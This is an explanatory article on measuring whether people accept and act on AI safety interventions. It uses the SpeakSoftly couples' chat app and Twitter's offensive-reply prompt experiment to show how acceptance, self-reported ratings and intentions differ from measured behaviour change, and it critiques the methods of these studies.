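# Do people accept and act on AI safety interventions? Measuring acceptance, perceived effectiveness and behaviour change

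## What is measured when an AI system steps in

An AI safety intervention is a step that an AI system takes to reduce harm from what a person writes, reads or does. It may be a warning that an answer could be wrong, a prompt before someone publishes a hostile post, a suggested rewording or a referral to a helpline. Studies of these interventions measure what people think of them, how people react when they appear, how people behave later, and whether they or others benefit. Researchers often use one word, such as "acceptance", for several of these measures.

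*SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes a chat app of the same name for couples. A large language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, checks each message for personal judgments, labels, commands and accusations against the other partner before it goes out. If one partner types "You're useless, you never help" and presses send, the app holds the message and opens a pop-up. The pop-up offers a gentler wording and advice from Nonviolent Communication, a method of talking through conflict in four steps (observations, feelings, needs, requests). The writer decides whether to use the new wording, and the other partner doesn't see the pop-up.

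Researchers could measure six things about this moment and what follows it:

- Acceptance: what the writer says about their willingness to have the pop-up, keep it or recommend it. Clicking on a suggestion does not count as acceptance.
- Perceived effectiveness: the writer's own rating of how well the pop-up worked, or would work.
- Intention: what the writer says they will do, for instance pause before replying in the next quarrel.
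- Uptake: what researchers observe the writer do when the pop-up appears. The writer might revise the message, cancel it, adopt the suggestion, or ignore it all and send the insult.
- Behaviour change: a difference in what the writer does, compared with what the same writer would have done without the pop-up.
- Outcome: the benefit that the new behaviour should bring, such as less abuse for the partner or a happier couple.

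Measures of acceptance, perceived effectiveness and intention all rely on self-report, while measuring uptake requires an observer or a log. Neither self-report nor observation is enough to establish behaviour change, because nobody can observe what the user would have done without the intervention.

Any of the six can change without the others. A writer may like the pop-up and ignore it every time. Another may hate it but accept the suggested wording because that is the fastest way to send the message. The log would then record uptake, while an interview the next day would reveal that the writer was about to delete the app. An intention formed in a calm hour may not survive the next quarrel. The writer may soften the message, then shout the original insult at their partner twenty minutes later. Behaviour can also improve without improving the outcome, if the partner reads the careful wording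 as cold. And a couple may grow happier because their money troubles ended, even if the pop-up had no effect.

Uptake of an intervention can be much larger than the resulting change in behaviour, as a large experiment on Twitter shows. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a prompt that appeared when a user was about to post a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive. Users revised 22% of the prompted replies and cancelled 9%, for a total uptake of 31%. Over the six weeks of the experiment, however, users in the prompted group sent only 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users who never saw a prompt. The uptake figure covers only prompted replies, and any edit counts as a revision. The behaviour change figure covers every offensive reply a user sent, including those sent after the user had reached the limit of two prompts a day.

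### What people say

A single rating question is the quickest instrument. It fits in the corner of a screen and allows a rough comparison between two versions of a feature. What it measures depends on its wording. "Would you keep this switched on?" measures acceptance, "Did this help?" measures perceived effectiveness, and "Will you use this next week?" measures intention. A low score doesn't show whether the person found the pop-up slow, insulting or irrelevant, and each problem would need a different fix.

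Longer questionnaires come from research on why people take up new software. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) explains use mainly by two beliefs, that a system is useful and that it is easy to use. Its successor, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), explains use by four factors. Performance expectancy is the belief that the system will help, and effort expectancy is the belief that it will be easy to use. Social influence is a person's belief that people who matter to them think they should use the system. Facilitating conditions are the support and equipment that make use possible. In the theory, these beliefs shape a person's intention to use the system, and intention shapes use.

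*Determining the acceptance of e-mental health interventions in elite athletes* (2024) uses typical items. Athletes rated their agreement, from 0 to 4, with statements such as "My coach would approve the use of a psychological online intervention" (social influence) and "Using a psychological online intervention would not be an additional burden for me" (effort expectancy). The study measures acceptance itself with four further items on behavioural intention, including "I would like to try a psychological online intervention". *Acceptance, needs and demands of e-mental health interventions in adolescent elite athletes* (2026) measures acceptance in the same way. In this literature, "acceptance was high" may therefore mean that people said they intended to use something, or only that they liked the idea of trying it, depending on the items used.

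Results are also hard to compare or reproduce because researchers routinely adjust the TAM and UTAUT questionnaires to their own case or write entirely new questions, as Lukas (2024) observes in *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health*. That study itself used adapted TAM and UTAUT questions to survey 444 members of the German public and 351 mental health specialists. The questionnaires also fit safety interventions poorly, because they suit a tool that a person picks up to get something done, and an intervention usually arrives uninvited in the middle of another task. It is unclear whether "using" a warning would mean reading it, obeying it or leaving it switched on.

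*Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* (Weiner, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) presents a much shorter instrument, the Acceptability of Intervention Measure (AIM). Respondents rate on a five-point scale how far they agree that an intervention meets their approval, that it is appealing to them, that they like it and that they welcome it. To test the scale, the researchers gave 326 mental health counsellors a short story about a therapist who was considering a new routine for tracking clients' progress. The counsellors then rated how acceptable the therapist found the routine, not how acceptable they found it themselves. Scores were higher when the therapist in the story was keener, and counsellors who reread the same story some weeks later gave similar answers (a correlation of 0.80 after a correction for measurement error).

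That is decent evidence that the AIM detects approval where it exists. But the test was incomplete because a design error removed two of the eight planned stories, and the scores for acceptability and for appropriateness (whether the routine suits the setting) overlapped heavily. The AIM's four statements are also close to synonyms, so they explain a low score no better than a single question would. Weiner and colleagues (2017) left open whether people with high scores go on to adopt an intervention. *Blurring the lines* (2024) points out that there is no agreed pass mark. An average of 3.9 out of 5 therefore means little alone, and is more useful when compared with a rival design's score from similar people.

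For reasons, health researchers often turn to the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability (TFA), which Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2017), in *Acceptability of healthcare interventions*, put forward. It splits acceptability into seven components, and it separates the acceptability that people anticipate from the acceptability they report after experience. Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2022), in *Development of a theory-informed questionnaire to assess the acceptability of healthcare interventions*, turned the framework into a questionnaire with one item for each component and one overall item. With the couples' pop-up in the blanks, the items would run roughly as follows:

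| Component | Item, adapted to the pop-up |
|---|---|
| Affective attitude | Did you like or dislike the pop-up? |
| Burden | How much effort did it take to read it? |
| Ethicality | Using it would have a moral or ethical consequence. |
| Perceived effectiveness | It improves the way I write to my partner. |
| Intervention coherence | It is clear to me how it will help. |
| Self-efficacy | How confident did you feel about using it? |
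| Opportunity costs | Using it interfered with my other priorities. |
| Overall | How acceptable was it to you? |

Perceived effectiveness is part of acceptability in this scheme. A total TFA score therefore mixes two of the six measures, and it could rise among people who have come to believe that the pop-up works but dislike it as much as before. There is also a statistical reason to be cautious about totals. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, had 128 Arabic-speaking refugees and immigrants rate therapy texts that either an AI or a human psychologist had adapted to their culture. The eight items had an internal consistency of only 0.60, where values near 1 mean that people who score high on one item also score high on the rest. This is unsurprising for a questionnaire that covers effort, ethics and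 confidence, but it is a reason to report the items separately. Sekhon and colleagues included the overall item for a related reason. Nobody knows how much weight each component carries in a person's final judgment, so they thought it safer to ask for that judgment directly.

Even carefully worded items can be hard to answer. When Sekhon and colleagues adapted the questionnaire to COVID-19 vaccination, they had 20 people think aloud as they answered. Five of the ten who had already had a first dose had difficulty with the ethicality item, which asks about moral consequences. The items on burden and perceived effectiveness caused no difficulty. Anyone who adapts the ethicality item to a chatbot warning should probably expect the same problem.

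The timing of the questions matters too. Ghiglieri, McCullough and colleagues (2026), in *Application of the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability in healthcare interventions*, reviewed 165 studies and study plans that used the TFA. In 116 of them, researchers assessed acceptability, or planned to, only after the intervention. Scores collected only afterwards cannot show whether people's views improved or worsened with experience. They may also miss people who dropped out, who are likely to include the least satisfied.

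Rankings avoid some of the vagueness of scales. Participants put several designs in order of preference, such as a warning, a suggested rewording and a ten-second delay. But one design always comes first, even when participants would rather have none of them. Interviews are the best source of reasons, and they were the usual method among the 64 completed studies in the review by Ghiglieri and colleagues. An interviewer may learn that the pop-up felt like a scolding from a schoolteacher, a reaction that no scale item covered. However, a couple of dozen interviews cannot establish how many users feel that way, and people may criticise a product less when its makers are present.

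### What people do

Software can log each reaction as it happens. When a system holds a message, the log would typically show whether the writer revised it, cancelled it or sent it unchanged. Twitter's log recorded these three outcomes, and users sent 69% of prompted replies unchanged. Such logs avoid errors of memory and answers meant to please the researcher, but they give little detail. Someone who sent a message unchanged may have considered the advice and rejected it, or dismissed the prompt without reading it. Messages counted as revised may contain an apology, a worse insult or only a corrected typo.

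Researchers have often used logs to measure opinion because logs are convenient. Sekhon and colleagues found that 55% of the systematic reviews they examined used behaviour, such as the rate at which people dropped out of a trial, as a sign of acceptability. They object that people leave trials for many other reasons, including mistrust of research and personal events, and that a dropout rate doesn't show which part of an intervention to fix. Clicks on a pop-up have the same weakness. If an app makes the suggested wording the largest button, high uptake may be due to the button's size.

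Human readers can judge whether a revised message is better for a few thousand messages. For millions, researchers use a toxicity score, which is an automatic classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. Researchers then need to set a threshold above which a message counts as offensive, and check that the threshold makes sense. Katsaros and colleagues had five people label each of 1,929 replies from a sample of those their algorithm had flagged. The majority judged the reply toxic in 95% of cases.

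In that check, the labellers saw only flagged replies, so they could catch false alarms but not abuse that the algorithm missed. This matters because the same algorithm both triggered the prompt and counted the offensive replies at the end. If a user responded to the prompt by rewriting an insult as sarcasm too subtle for the algorithm to detect, the experiment would have recorded an improvement. Having the results judged independently, by a second classifier or by human readers who do not know which group a message came from, would reduce this risk.

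The recipient of the messages can supply evidence that logs and classifiers do not contain. A partner can report whether messages have become kinder and whether arguments end sooner, which is closer to the outcome than anything the writer does in response to a pop-up. The partner's report is still subjective, though. It also reflects the rest of the relationship, and a partner who knows that the couple is testing an app may look for signs that it works.

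Records of later activity let researchers follow users for weeks, not just at the moment of the intervention. On a platform, researchers can count how many offensive posts a user writes after the first prompt, how often the user deletes posts (a possible sign of regret), and how many offensive replies the user receives (an outcome). Katsaros and colleagues set out to examine all three. These records cover only one platform, so someone who behaves better on Twitter but worse in a private group chat would look like a success in Twitter's data.

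Where no records exist, researchers send a follow-up survey with questions such as "In the past two weeks, how often did you insult your partner in a message?" The answers are self-reports, not observations, because respondents have to notice the behaviour, remember it, add it up and be willing to admit to it. They can be mistaken for a measurement of lasting behaviour change because the question is about behaviour and is asked weeks later.

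### Why behaviour change needs a control group

Some people who see the pop-up would have held back the insult anyway, so their restraint should not be counted as an effect of the pop-up. Researchers can't correct for this by studying only the people who saw it, however closely. They usually add a control group, assigning people at random either to get the intervention or to go without it, and then compare the two groups. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups about equal in temper, mood and intentions, so the control group provides an estimate of what the others would have done without the intervention. At Twitter, 109,501 users could see prompts and 109,551 could not. The first group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each and the second 6.20, so the estimated effect was a reduction of 0.40 offensive replies per user.

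Those averages include everyone in each group, even users who dismissed every prompt. This is an intention-to-treat comparison, in which researchers compare everyone assigned to the intervention with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they used what they were offered. An invented example shows the danger of leaving out people who ignored the intervention.

Suppose half of an app's users are calm and send one insult a week, while the other half are hot-tempered and send five. The calm users accept the suggested wordings, the hot-tempered ones dismiss them, and the suggestions don't change how many insults anyone sends. A researcher who compares accepters with dismissers will find one insult a week against five, and may report an 80% reduction. The intention-to-treat comparison correctly finds no effect, because the group with suggestions and the control group both average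 three insults. If the suggestions did work and halved the calm users' insults, the average with suggestions would fall to 2.75, about 8% below the control group's 3. This is much smaller than the 50% drop among people who took the advice, but it is the figure a company needs to predict the effect of switching the feature on for everybody.

Even in a randomised study, an intervention can bias self-reports by strengthening social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. People who have spent two weeks with an app that flags insults know which answer the researchers hope for, while the control group has not had that cue. If both groups then fill in a survey about their own insults, the app users may report fewer simply because they have become more embarrassed to admit to them. Part or all of the difference between the groups could therefore be a difference in candour.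 Message logs are less exposed to this bias, although people who know that researchers can read their messages may write more politely during the study.

Regression to the mean also creates a false effect. Safety interventions tend to appear at extreme moments, such as the worst message of a bad evening, and people tend to drift back towards their usual level whether or not anyone steps in. Users entered the Twitter experiment by writing a reply that qualified for a prompt, and half of them were never shown one. Across both groups, 63% wrote only one such reply in the six weeks. If Twitter had shown the prompt to everyone, with no comparison group, it would have found that most users never repeated the offence, and it might have concluded that the prompt was the reason. The 63% somewhat overstates how many had calmed down, because some users will have joined near the end and had little time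 to offend again. The comparison between groups does not depend on that figure, because Katsaros and colleagues assigned each user to a group at the first qualifying reply. Both groups therefore started from the same sort of heated moment, and any natural cooling-off should have lowered both averages alike.

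## How well ratings and intentions predict what people do

A company that wants to know whether a warning will change behaviour usually starts by asking people, because a field experiment like Twitter's takes weeks and many users. How well the answers can replace an experiment depends on how closely they match what people later do. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with health behaviours such as exercise, diet and smoking, and only recently with AI systems.

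### From intention to behaviour

The simplest test is to ask people what they intend to do, wait, and record what they do. Researchers express the match as a correlation, which is 0 when there is no consistent relationship and 1 when the match is perfect. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined six meta-analyses, each of which pools the results of many studies. Intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.42 across 465 studies. Attitudes, meaning how good or bad people think it would be to do something, correlated with it at 0.30 across 426 studies. Attitudes are the closest thing to acceptance in this literature, although they concern the behaviour (no longer insulting one's partner) rather than the device that encourages it.

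Past behaviour explains much of this. Someone who already runs three times a week intends to run next week and then does, but their behaviour hasn't changed. In the 239 studies that allowed for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.22 for intentions and 0.14 for attitudes. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, so intentions account for about 5% of the differences that past behaviour leaves unexplained. That may be a slight underestimate, because studies often measure past and later behaviour with the same questions, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

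Even a high correlation would not show that changing someone's intention changes their behaviour. To test whether it does, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, then measured behaviour. On average, the treatments shifted intention by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36.

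The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Suppose partners rate the statement "I will pause before replying in our next argument" from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A d of 0.66 means the treated group averages about one point higher (0.66 × 1.5). If the number of insults people send has a standard deviation of 5 a week, a d of 0.36 means the treated group averages 1.8 fewer insults a week. When scores follow a bell curve, these effects mean that the average treated person has a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group and behaves better than about 64% of it. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

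Behaviour therefore changed a little more than half as much as intention. Halving a new pop-up's effect on intentions may not predict its effect on behaviour, though, because Webb and Sheeran included only experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. Many attempts achieve less. Conner and Norman cite a meta-analysis of 70 interventions that tried to change intentions, with an average effect of 0.34.

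The ratio of behaviour change to intention change also overstates the effect of intention. In 15 further experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined, intention hardly changed (d = 0.07), yet behaviour still changed by 0.20. Compared with those 15, the experiments that succeeded in changing intention shifted it by an extra 0.59 and behaviour by an extra 0.16, a ratio of just over a quarter. This is a rough calculation, since the two sets of experiments probably differed in other ways too, but it suggests that some treatments changed behaviour by other means, such as making people more confident that they could do it. A pop-up could likewise reduce insults merely by making them slower to send, and a questionnaire about intentions would miss that effect.

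Later meta-analyses have found different ratios of behaviour change to intention change. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intention shifted by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, a ratio of one-third. In 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, the shifts were 0.64 and 0.41, a ratio of nearly two-thirds. In Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis, experiments with larger effects on intention also tended to have larger effects on behaviour, with a correlation of 0.57.

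Webb and Sheeran found that a change in intention had less effect on behaviour when people had little control over the behaviour, when it was likely to be habitual, and when researchers followed people for longer than about 11 weeks. The effect was also weaker for risky behaviour, which is often an unplanned reaction to a social situation. An insult typed during an argument is quick, reactive and, for some couples, habitual, so the pooled averages probably overstate how much a change in intention would affect it.

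Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one analysis that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable over time and 0.27 among people whose intentions were not.

People who say they won't do something are more likely to follow through than people who say they will. In an earlier review of health behaviours, Sheeran found that typically 93% of people who did not intend to take a recommended action didn't take it, while about half of those who intended to act did so. By analogy, "I would never use this" deserves more weight than "I would definitely use this".

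### Choosing the better message

Designers often have several drafts of a warning and want to know which will work best. Health campaigns usually ask members of the audience how convincing or effective each draft is, then keep the one rated highest. These ratings measure perceived effectiveness, and for a long time the evidence seemed to support relying on them. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes towards what it recommended.

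In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested the method more directly, using 151 comparisons in which researchers had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion for two messages. The message with the higher rating was more persuasive in 58% of the comparisons, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the correlation between how the messages ranked in the ratings and how they ranked in actual persuasiveness was about zero (−0.05).

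The two results are compatible because the correlation of 0.41 compares people, while the 58% compares messages. The correlation means that people who rate a message highly tend to have more favourable attitudes. An invented example with two pop-ups, each shown to three writers, shows the difference.

| Pop-up | Ratings out of 10 | Fewer insults per week, same writers | Average rating | Average reduction |
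|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 4 |

Ratings and reductions correlate at 0.83 across the six writers. A researcher could report this as strong support for ratings, but a designer who followed the ratings would choose pop-up A, which works less well.

O'Keefe has a plausible explanation for why people's ratings and behaviour go together even when ratings don't identify the better message. People who are already close to changing find messages in favour of the change convincing. A smoker who has set a date to quit thinks the advert makes a good point, while a committed smoker thinks it is stupid. Six months later only the first has quit, but the advert may have had no effect on either. Similarly, a partner who has resolved to argue more kindly would probably praise the pop-up, but would probably have sent fewer insults even without it.

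Researchers who use such ratings in health campaigns, including Seth Noar and colleagues, have defended them. Noar's team pooled six studies that showed people anti-smoking messages and then followed them over time. Ratings correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and at 0.20 with behaviour such as quitting. These are again correlations across people, so O'Keefe's explanation could account for them.

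A randomised trial in which Noar took part provides stronger evidence. In 2021 the researchers assigned 1,514 American teenagers who vaped or were open to vaping to watch either adverts from a government anti-vaping campaign or neutral videos about e-cigarettes. The teenagers watched them in three weekly sessions and answered a final survey a week later. The adverts received higher effectiveness ratings than the neutral videos at the first session, and the teenagers who watched them ended the trial less open to vaping (2.18 against 2.36 on a four-point scale). The ratings therefore correctly predicted which videos would work better.

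Choosing between campaign adverts and neutral videos is easier than the choice a designer usually faces, however, because the neutral videos weren't meant to discourage vaping. The trial also made a harder comparison, between campaign adverts about damage to health and ones about addiction. Teenagers rated the health adverts as affecting them more (3.99 against 3.80 out of 5), but the two groups ended up about equally open to vaping (2.16 and 2.21), and the small difference could easily be chance. The campaign adverts beat the neutral videos by 0.89 standard deviations on perceived effect but by only 0.17 on openness to vaping, so the ratings also overstated the size of the campaign's effect. Openness to vaping is itself self-reported, so the trial did not test whether ratings predict who vapes.

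The trial is still useful for deciding how to word the questions. Some were about the advert's effect on the viewer, such as whether it discouraged them from vaping, and others were about the advert itself, such as whether it grabbed their attention. Answers about the effect on the viewer predicted later openness to vaping about twice as strongly as answers about the advert.

Joseph Cappella and colleagues have a better reply to O'Keefe's explanation. They found that one group's average ratings of anti-smoking messages predicted how individual viewers responded. A viewer's own readiness to change can't explain this, because the ratings came from the group. But they mostly measured what viewers intended to do, and didn't test whether those intentions led to action.

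O'Keefe's count is the more relevant evidence for choosing between two serious drafts, and it gives little reason to trust the ratings. The 58% figure may somewhat understate their accuracy, because when two messages work about equally well, chance determines which one does better in a study, and even a perfect rating would often appear wrong. But in those cases a designer also gains little by choosing correctly.

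### Remembered and recorded use

Technology-acceptance questionnaires have a similar problem. In 2010 Mark Turner and colleagues reviewed 79 studies to test whether scores on the Technology Acceptance Model predict actual use. People who intended to use a system usually did use it, but beliefs about its usefulness and ease of use were less reliable predictors. Asking people whether they intend to follow a warning should therefore predict their behaviour better than asking whether they find it useful.

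Many studies of technology acceptance also measure "use" by asking people how much they use the system. People who tend to give generous answers will score high on both intention and use, which inflates the correlation between the two. Logs of actual use avoid this problem. Self-reports don't always make an intervention look more effective, though. In Webb and Sheeran's experiments, changes in intention typically had larger effects on objective measures of behaviour than on self-reported ones. Faulty memory may be one reason, since random errors in people's answers can obscure a real difference between groups.

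A study of chatbot users shows how faulty memory can be. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 Americans how they used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions, then had them upload their chat histories for automatic analysis. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The researchers sorted the personal questions into eight roles that the chatbot plays. In four of them, it supplies the judgment, the decision or the words, as when someone asks "What should my fitness goals be?" In the other four, it helps people work things out for themselves, for instance by listing ways to identify a fitness goal.

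Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used most. Guessing at random among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. Participants tended to underreport having the chatbot make a decision, which was the most common role in the logs but came third in their own accounts. They tended to overreport asking it to lay out different perspectives without a verdict, which came second in their accounts but second to last in the logs. The results were similar when the researchers counted only messages from the previous six months, the period the questions asked about.

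The roles recorded in the logs may also be inaccurate, because a language model assigned them. The model agreed with one human labeller on 72% of a test sample and with another on 74%, and participants may have interpreted the role descriptions differently from how the model applied them. After seeing five screens of charts about their use, 92% of participants agreed that the analysis was accurate. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" This agreement is some evidence that the analysis was right, but seeing the charts may have made participants more inclined to believe them.

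After seeing their results, 19 of the 52 participants said they intended to rely less on the chatbot for judgments and decisions. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether they did. A later survey would have been a poor way to find out, because the analysis had just made participants more aware of their habits. They might have reported more reliance than before even if they were relying on the chatbot less. Social desirability would instead lead them to underreport their reliance, and researchers could not separate these two errors from a real change using a survey alone.

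People may also struggle to put their preferences into words, even when they can see their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, paid 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times, then write instructions for an AI to make similar choices for them. Participants could look at their earlier choices while writing, and could earn more if the AI chose well. They then made 13 new choices themselves. An AI given only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an AI given only the written instructions. An AI given only two earlier choices predicted as well as one given the instructions.

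The difference was statistically significant but small, at less than half a choice out of 13, and instructions predicted choices better than past choices did for about a quarter of the participants. The result is therefore no reason to dismiss what people say about themselves. Instructions written by an AI instead of by the participants predicted about as well as past choices did, which suggests that the preferences could be put into words but that people had trouble doing so.

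These conditions were also very favourable for stated preferences, because the new decisions closely resembled the old ones, came in the same session, and involved no anger or temptation. It is much harder for people to predict how they will respond to a pop-up that appears during a quarrel.

Ellis and Huang also asked each participant which of the two AIs should choose on their behalf. Most picked the one they believed would predict them better, but they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance. This is a direct test of an AI system's perceived effectiveness, but participants had not yet seen either AI make a choice, so the finding applies best to ratings that people give before they have any experience of a system.

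### When to rely on self-report

Some outcomes depend entirely on how a person felt, such as whether a warning humiliated them or a referral to a helpline seemed like a brush-off, and logs don't record this. If an intervention is meant to make people less lonely or couples happier, their own answers are the main evidence of success, though the study still needs a control group.

Ratings are also a reasonable way to narrow down a long list of designs. No team can run an experiment as large as Twitter's for each of a dozen draft prompts, but ratings from a few hundred people can show that a prompt is confusing or insulting, or that most users would switch it off. It helps to ask how pleasant the prompt is as well as how useful. In a meta-analysis that Conner and Norman cite, how pleasant or unpleasant people found a behaviour predicted changes in it even after the researchers controlled for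 past behaviour (a correlation of 0.13), while beliefs about its benefits hardly did (0.05).

Choosing designs by their ratings could mean rejecting the most effective one, because it may be unpopular. A ten-second delay before sending a message could annoy nearly everybody and still prevent more insults than a well-liked suggestion. Since ratings are so poor at ranking serious contenders, it would be sensible to use them only to remove designs with obvious faults, and then to test how the rest affect behaviour, including those with mediocre scores.

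A clear effect on intentions in a randomised study is a good reason to test behaviour, and can help researchers decide how large that test should be. In Webb and Sheeran's experiments, the average effect size was 0.66 for intention and 0.36 for behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting effects of these sizes, a study needs about 36 people per group for intention and about 121 for behaviour. With only 36 per group, researchers would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect on behaviour, and could easily conclude that an effective intervention had failed.

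## Couples whose angry messages were intercepted

In their April 2026 paper, *SpeakSoftly*, Ka I Chan and colleagues conclude that the warmest version of the couples' chat app of the same name significantly reduced verbal aggression. They tested the app almost entirely by asking people about it, and all their statistics on its effects come from questionnaires, even though they also had the couples' stored conversations.

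### How the app steps in

Before building the app, the researchers interviewed nine people who had tried techniques such as Nonviolent Communication in fights with a partner. The interviewees knew the techniques but struggled to use them once they were angry. One described small disagreements that ended in "swear words and personal attacks". The researchers therefore designed the app to interrupt people as they send a message, instead of training them beforehand.

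Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google language model, classifies each message as destructive or normal. The destructive category includes personal attacks, commands and obvious sarcasm meant to hurt. Everything else counts as normal, including complaints about one's own mood and affectionate exaggeration such as "You'll be the death of me one day, hmph!" The model is told that most messages are normal and that it should intervene as little as necessary.

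The pop-up for destructive messages comes in three versions:

- The basic reminder states only that the app has detected verbal aggression.
- The neutral guide describes the feelings and needs that may lie behind the message, points out the hurtful phrase, summarises the four steps of Nonviolent Communication and suggests a new wording.
- The empathetic guide gives similar advice in the voice of a warm friend, with emojis. Users who successfully revise a held message get a thumbs-up and a point on a private scoreboard.

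The user can then edit the message or press "skip" to send the original. No button inserts the suggested wording. In both guides, users can also click a robot icon for an analysis of what each partner may be feeling and needing, based on the last 20 messages.

Chan and colleagues hid all of this from the other partner because a visible third party can seem like a referee and make couples compete over who is right. They left the final wording to the user because automatic messages would leave the partner wondering how much of the kindness was real. The idea for the rewards came from an interviewee who said staying calm just made him feel wronged, since he got nothing in return.

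Each version adds several features at once, so it is hard to tell which feature makes a difference. The researchers credit the empathetic guide's results to its tone, but it also had the rewards, and nine participants said the rewards encouraged them. The difference in tone may also have been smaller than intended, because the researchers describe the neutral guide as "robotic" but instructed its model to use an "empathetic tone".

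The scoreboard could even encourage aggression, because users earn points only by revising a message that the app has held, not by writing kindly from the start. One participant said, "I want to collect more thumbs-ups".

### Four discussions and a month of real conflicts

The researchers recruited 21 couples who often argued by text and used verbal aggression. Three couples withdrew, and the researchers excluded five more people whose screens were too small. That left 31 people, with an average age of 24.

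In the simulated phase, each couple had four text discussions of up to 16 minutes over eight days, one without pop-ups and one with each version of the pop-up. Partners first listed topics they disagreed about, leaving out any that were too sensitive. They rated each topic from 1 to 7 on how much emotion it aroused, how much it threatened the relationship and how sensitive it had been in the past. The researchers dropped topics with extreme scores and balanced the rest across the four conditions, so that average intensity in each was between 12.1 and 12.4 out of 21.

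The real-life phase lasted four weeks. Couples opened the app when they felt a conflict starting, and seven couples (14 people) used all three versions, each version in a different conflict. Because this group was small and its conflicts varied, the researchers ran significance tests only on data from the simulated phase.

After each discussion, participants filled in a questionnaire with scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the median scores and the pairs of conditions that differed significantly.

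| Measure | No pop-ups | Basic reminder | Neutral guide | Empathetic guide | Friedman χ²(3) | Significant differences (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 25.95 | Empathetic above none (<.001) and reminder (.002) |
| Perceived effectiveness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 14.40 | Empathetic above none (.017) |
| "Behavioral and interaction changes" | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 20.94 | Empathetic above none (.002) and reminder (.003); neutral above none (.012) |
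| "Cognitive and emotional shifts" | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00 | 16.04 | Empathetic above none (.008) and reminder (.003) |
| Relationship quality | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 18.30 | Empathetic above none (.004); neutral above none (.047) |

The Friedman test ranks each person's four scores and checks whether some conditions rank higher than chance would explain. Perceived effectiveness could therefore differ significantly across conditions even though every median was 5. *SpeakSoftly* reports an overall p-value below .001 for that measure. It should be about .002, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

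The statistic also indicates how closely people agreed on the ranking. With 31 people and four conditions, it would reach its maximum of 93 if everyone ranked the conditions identically. It reached 28% of that maximum for acceptance, 23% for behaviour and 15% for perceived effectiveness. People were especially divided on the basic reminder, with the middle half of its effectiveness ratings spread over three points.

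The two guides did not differ significantly on any of the five measures. In interviews, however, 70% of participants ranked the empathetic guide as most effective, 21% the neutral guide and 9% the basic reminder. (These percentages fit 33 people, not 31, so they probably include some whom the researchers excluded from the statistics.) The preference may look much clearer in the rankings than in the ratings because people had to choose even if they saw little difference.

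### Problems with the comparisons

All couples appear to have had the discussion without pop-ups first. The procedure diagram in *SpeakSoftly* places it before the other three, and only those three changed order from couple to couple. By the second discussion, couples were used to the app and to scheduled arguments, so some of the improvement over the first might have happened even without pop-ups.

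Comparisons among the three versions avoid this problem, so the empathetic guide's advantage over the basic reminder is the most trustworthy result. It may even be an underestimate. One participant said of phrases the app had flagged, "I remembered this, and consciously avoided those hurtful phrases". A couple who learned this from a guide would still have remembered it when they moved on to the basic reminder, because the day off between discussions was long enough for them to calm down but too short for them to forget.

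The tests also treat 31 people as independent, although most of them rated the same conversation as their partner. *Representativeness of Observed Couple Interaction* (Foster, Caplan and Howe, 1997) used the number of couples as the sample size when testing significance. Counted that way, SpeakSoftly's sample was 16, made up of 15 couples and one person whose partner the researchers had excluded. The neutral guide's effect on relationship quality (p = .047) might well not be significant after such a correction.

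Balancing the topics by intensity may not have made them equally likely to provoke hostility. *Discussion Topic and Observed Behavior in Couples' Problem-Solving Conversations* (Williamson, Hanna and colleagues, 2013) used recordings of 402 newlywed couples discussing a disagreement. The topic predicted how negatively they behaved, even after accounting for how difficult the couple found the topic. On a scale from 1 to 9, husbands' negativity averaged 2.50 when couples discussed chores and 1.84 when they discussed plans and decisions. The SpeakSoftly study had so few couples that an uneven mix of topics could have favoured one version by chance.

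### What the questionnaire measured

A single item measured acceptance, defined as whether participants found the intervention helpful, were willing to continue participating, or would recommend it to others. The first of these is perceived effectiveness, and the second may reflect participants' opinion of the study more than of the app. Someone who found the pop-up useful but irritating could reasonably have answered either 2 or 6.

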